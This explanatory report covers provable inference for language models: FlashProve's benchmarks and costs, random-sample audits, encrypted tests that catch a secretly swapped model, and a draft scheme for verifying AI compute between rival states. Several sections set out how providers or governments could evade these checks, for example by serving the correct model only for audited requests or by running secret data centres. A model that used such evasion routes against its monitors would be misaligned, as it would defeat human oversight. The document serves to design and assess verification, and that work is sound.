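In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents proofs of inference as a defence against routing services that secretly substitute another model and against attackers who alter the output. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, 1.6 million times as many as the largest language model for which South and colleagues produced proofs in 2024.

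Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only some of its parts, about 17 billion parameters, work on any one token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the work of proving grows with those 17 billion and not with all 400 billion. The proof also has to show that the model chose the right parts. The tests gave these results on one Nvidia H100 with 24 processor cores:

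| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving one request by itself | 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 requests together | 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens per second |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof, without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, explains that each proof in the main test covers only the first output token after the prompt. In a further test, proofs covering every token of the reply took no measurably longer to produce, and the rate was about 39 reply tokens per second.

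FlashProve supports only greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the token with the highest score. Many services choose partly at random to make the text more varied. Greedy decoding would be an advantage for insurance claims, because an insurer that ran the same claim file five times would get the same recommendation each time and could not pick the one it preferred. The insurer could still change the standing instructions between runs, but these are part of x and the court would see them.

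The prototype also limits the request and reply to a combined 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words, and many claim files are longer. In August, the company Attestable announced a competing system with a limit of 16,000 tokens, although noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

FlashProve also proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. A provider that serves the usual version, with decimal fractions, may sometimes get a different token when two scores are nearly equal, and it could not then prove its answer. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept that it cannot prove some answers it computed honestly.

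The provider returns the answer before proving it. This delay hardly matters to a court, but an AI agent could act on an answer before anyone discovers that it was tampered with.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol rejects false claims and hides the weights. The team also released two checking programs, a fast one for daily use and a slow one that accepts only statements the machine-checked proofs cover. The two agreed on every test, but the team does not promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match. Nobody has formally verified the program that creates the inference proofs. An error in that program could leak the weights, but it could not make a correct checker accept a false answer.

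### What the proofs cost

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same requests with vLLM, a common program for serving models, and about 94 times as much when vLLM ran at the heaviest load tested. According to 孙, the comparison covers only the phase in which vLLM reads the prompt. Writing a reply one token at a time takes more GPU time per token than reading, so the ratio should be lower when compared with the GPU time for serving a full request, especially if the reply is long.

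These ratios would make proofs impractical for a chat service with billions of requests, but they are much less of an obstacle when decisions are few and important. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year could have every recommendation proved, in batches of 24, in about 260 hours (less than 11 days) on one H100. The proofs would total about 1.9 terabytes. These figures assume that every claim file fits within the limit.

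FlashProve has a large lead over earlier systems, but its exact size is hard to state. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe the 2025 system zkGPT as a partial implementation that covers a single token. Their own system proves every token of a reply, but for models much smaller than Maverick.

| System | Model | Proving speed in tokens per minute | Time to check |
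|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | About 1 | 17.7 hours |
| FlashProve, counting the prompt | Llama 4 Maverick | About 6,600 | 17 seconds |
| FlashProve, counting only the reply | Llama 4 Maverick | About 2,300 | Not reported |

DeepProve reached 1,855 tokens per minute running on several machines. VerInf ran on a small desktop computer, and its proof for 1,000 tokens was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times the size of one from FlashProve. These tests all used different hardware and tasks, so the table gives only a rough idea of relative speed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) found no announcement that anyone would use FlashProve commercially.

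### Checking a random sample

A provider can lower the cost by proving only some of its answers. Suppose it secretly sends a share f of requests to a cheaper model. If an auditor picks n answers at random and demands a proof for each, the chance of picking at least one fake is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

When the provider fakes 1% of its answers, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of answers that are fake | Checks needed for a 95% chance of picking one |
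|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Proving 1% of all answers with FlashProve would add 72% to 94% to the normal serving bill (0.01 × 72 to 0.01 × 94) if the bill covered only reading prompts, and less with long replies. But the number of checks needed depends on the share of fakes and hardly at all on traffic volume. A provider with ten million answers a month would also need only about 300 proofs for the same 95% chance of catching a fake, which would add 0.2% to 0.3% to its bill.

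The auditor must pick the sample after the provider has committed to its answers, for example by publishing the root of a hash tree over the day's receipts. If the provider knows in advance which requests the auditor will check, it can use the right model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. The provider can also leave the cheaper model's answers out of the tree, so customers have to check that their own receipts are in it.

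Checking a fake doesn't always expose it, because the proof shows only that the committed model turns x into y, and a cheaper model will sometimes give the same y. If the answer is only "refuse" or "approve" and the two models agree on 90% of claims, only a tenth of the fakes can be detected. If 1% of answers are fake, the chance that 300 checks expose the provider then falls from 95% to about 26%. Fakes that match the audited model's answer don't harm policyholders, but the insurer has still paid for a model it didn't get.

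Someone with the weights can also rerun the sampled requests, which takes about as much compute as serving them once. An auditor who does this needs access to the weights, which many developers won't allow, and relying parties have to trust the auditor. Rounding differences between machines complicate the comparison with the original outputs, but engineers can mostly remove them by fixing the order of the calculations.

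Random checks deter routine cheating but offer little protection to an individual policyholder. If the provider tampered with one of 100,000 answers, a random check of 300 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. The court should instead demand a proof for the disputed answer, which takes about a minute.

### Cheaper tests for a swapped model

Some lightweight proofs sample within a single calculation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in a hash tree. The checker follows a few random paths from the output back towards the input and recomputes the values along the way. This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes, but a few wrong values may go undetected. The method works best against a provider that handles many requests and faces a penalty if caught.

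A statistical test can expose a swapped model without a proof of the whole calculation, but it fails if the provider recognises the test and uses the correct model only for that. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this by hiding the test inside the customer's own request. The customer encrypts the request so that the provider can compute on it without reading it, and adds three secret test tokens at random positions. The request is set up so that these tokens do not affect the rest of the text. The provider returns the model's scores for every possible next token, and the customer compares the scores at the test positions with a list computed in advance.

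Pal and colleagues measured how far the scores differ, on models from the Llama and Qwen families. These are the results for Llama:

| What the provider ran | Difference in scores |
|---|---|
| The right model, with ordinary rounding differences | At most 4 |
| The model after one step of fine-tuning on one example | At least 471 |
| A very slightly simplified version | At least 833 |
| An 8-bit compressed version | At least 3,499 |
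| A different model of the same family | At least 329,096 |

For Qwen, rounding produced differences of up to 10.9, so the paper recommends treating any difference above 15 to 20 as coming from a different model. Honest and dishonest behaviour differ enough that false alarms should be rare on models like these, which had at most 8 billion parameters.

To cheat safely, a provider would have to find all three test tokens, which could be in any of 176,851 sets of positions in a request with 100 other tokens. It could instead skip some tokens at random. If it skips one, it still passes the test 97% of the time but saves almost nothing. If it skips half, it passes about 12% of the time, so a customer would notice within a few requests.

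The method also assumes that the weights are public and needs someone trustworthy to compute the list of correct scores. Computing on encrypted text is slow too. Pal and colleagues reported that, for one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model, their method was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge system they knew of, but they published in February, before FlashProve, so the comparison doesn't include it.

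### What still needs a signer

A valid proof shows the court that the weights behind commitment C produce this refusal from this claim file, but not that C belongs to the model the auditor examined. The audit statement contains the hash 4be1…, which identifies the stored files, while C covers a converted version of the weights. Somebody has to sign a statement that links C to that hash.

An auditor with the weights could convert them and check C directly. Alternatively, an auditor could send the 500 test claims to the developer and require a proof of each answer under C. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove all 500 in about 80 minutes if the claims are short enough. The auditor could then sign a result for C without holding the weights, and anyone with the test claims and the proofs could confirm the score.

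The court also needs evidence that C was the commitment everyone else saw, since a provider could show customers one value and the auditor another. A transparency log would reveal the discrepancy.

Someone must also sign for the date. Unlike a chip, which can report only on its present state, a provider that has kept the weights can produce a proof eighteen months after the refusal. This is very useful to a court, but the proof cannot show that the model ran on the day in question. A receipt or timestamp from that day would have to establish what x and y were.

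No proof shows that the model is good, so the court still has to rely on an auditor to judge which error rate is acceptable and whether the test claims were representative. The auditor has less to vouch for, though, because the court no longer has to take anyone's word that the audited weights produced the refusal.

### Rival states

A court can usually find an auditor or authority that both parties accept, but two rival governments checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement may not be able to. Neither would rely on the other's cloud companies, and a Chinese inspector has little reason to believe a report signed by an American chip.

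Zero-knowledge proofs help because each government can run the checking program on its own computers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one use Anthropic has in mind is checking that a provider's chips are serving approved models. But proofs of inference show only that certain work took place. If they account for the work of 6,000 chips in a data centre with 10,000, the other 4,000 could be training a forbidden model.

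Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes to record everything instead. The paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. It calls the state that owns the data centre the prover and the state that checks it the verifier. Inspection would work as follows:

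1. Devices on the data centre's network cables copy the traffic to and from the AI servers and hash it. The verifier receives only the signed hashes.
2. The prover stores the original data.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to load the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the work and release an answer in a form that both sides agreed in advance, such as whether an approved model did the work.

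Each side contributes its own chips and the system compares their results, so neither has to trust the other's chips. If the prover's computer falsely reports an approved model, the verifier's computer will produce a different result. If the verifier's device sends out secrets in place of a hash, the prover will notice, because it receives a copy of everything the device sends and can recompute the hash. The only parts both sides must trust are simple components without digital logic, such as those that split the light in a cable, and both can inspect these.

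This avoids the problem of building electronics that both sides trust. Arms-control researchers have tried to do that for two nuclear powers for about three decades, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The design relies on random checks by the verifier and on the prover wanting to keep any cheating secret. Like a dishonest auditor, the prover has no incentive to cheat when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain. Suppose the verifier checks one in a thousand pieces of work. A secret project with 10,000 pieces would escape checking only about 0.005% of the time (0.999^10,000), but one with 100 pieces would escape about 90% of the time, so the system protects much better against large violations than against small ones.

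Cankaya wants the equipment to be ready within weeks or months and to cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. Zero-knowledge proofs, the backup plan, would remove the need for the sealed computers but aren't yet mature enough.

### Objections to the design

The most serious objection is that the system monitors only the data centres the verifier knows about. A government that can build a secret one with help from its own companies doesn't need to deceive any network device. An agreement would also need a way to track chips from the factory onwards, or good intelligence about where they went. The working draft provides neither, and the problem seems as much political as technical.

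False alarms could also destroy an agreement. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work every day. If honest errors, such as a corrupted bit in memory, made one check in a million fail, three million checks a day would produce about three false alarms. Treating each one as a violation would soon end the treaty, but ignoring them would let the prover pass off real cheating as error. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, which the draft does not specify.

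The system also depends on guards, cameras and inspectors to ensure that nobody bypasses the devices on the cables. A government might not want a rival's inspectors in its most valuable data centres, especially if those also do military work. The prover could also build a replica of the whole system, practise attacks on it in private, and use only the ones that work reliably. Cankaya answers that such an attack would have to defeat every layer of defence at once, each time, but admits that the analysis of possible attackers is underdeveloped. The design is not yet developed enough for a team to attack a working version in a laboratory.
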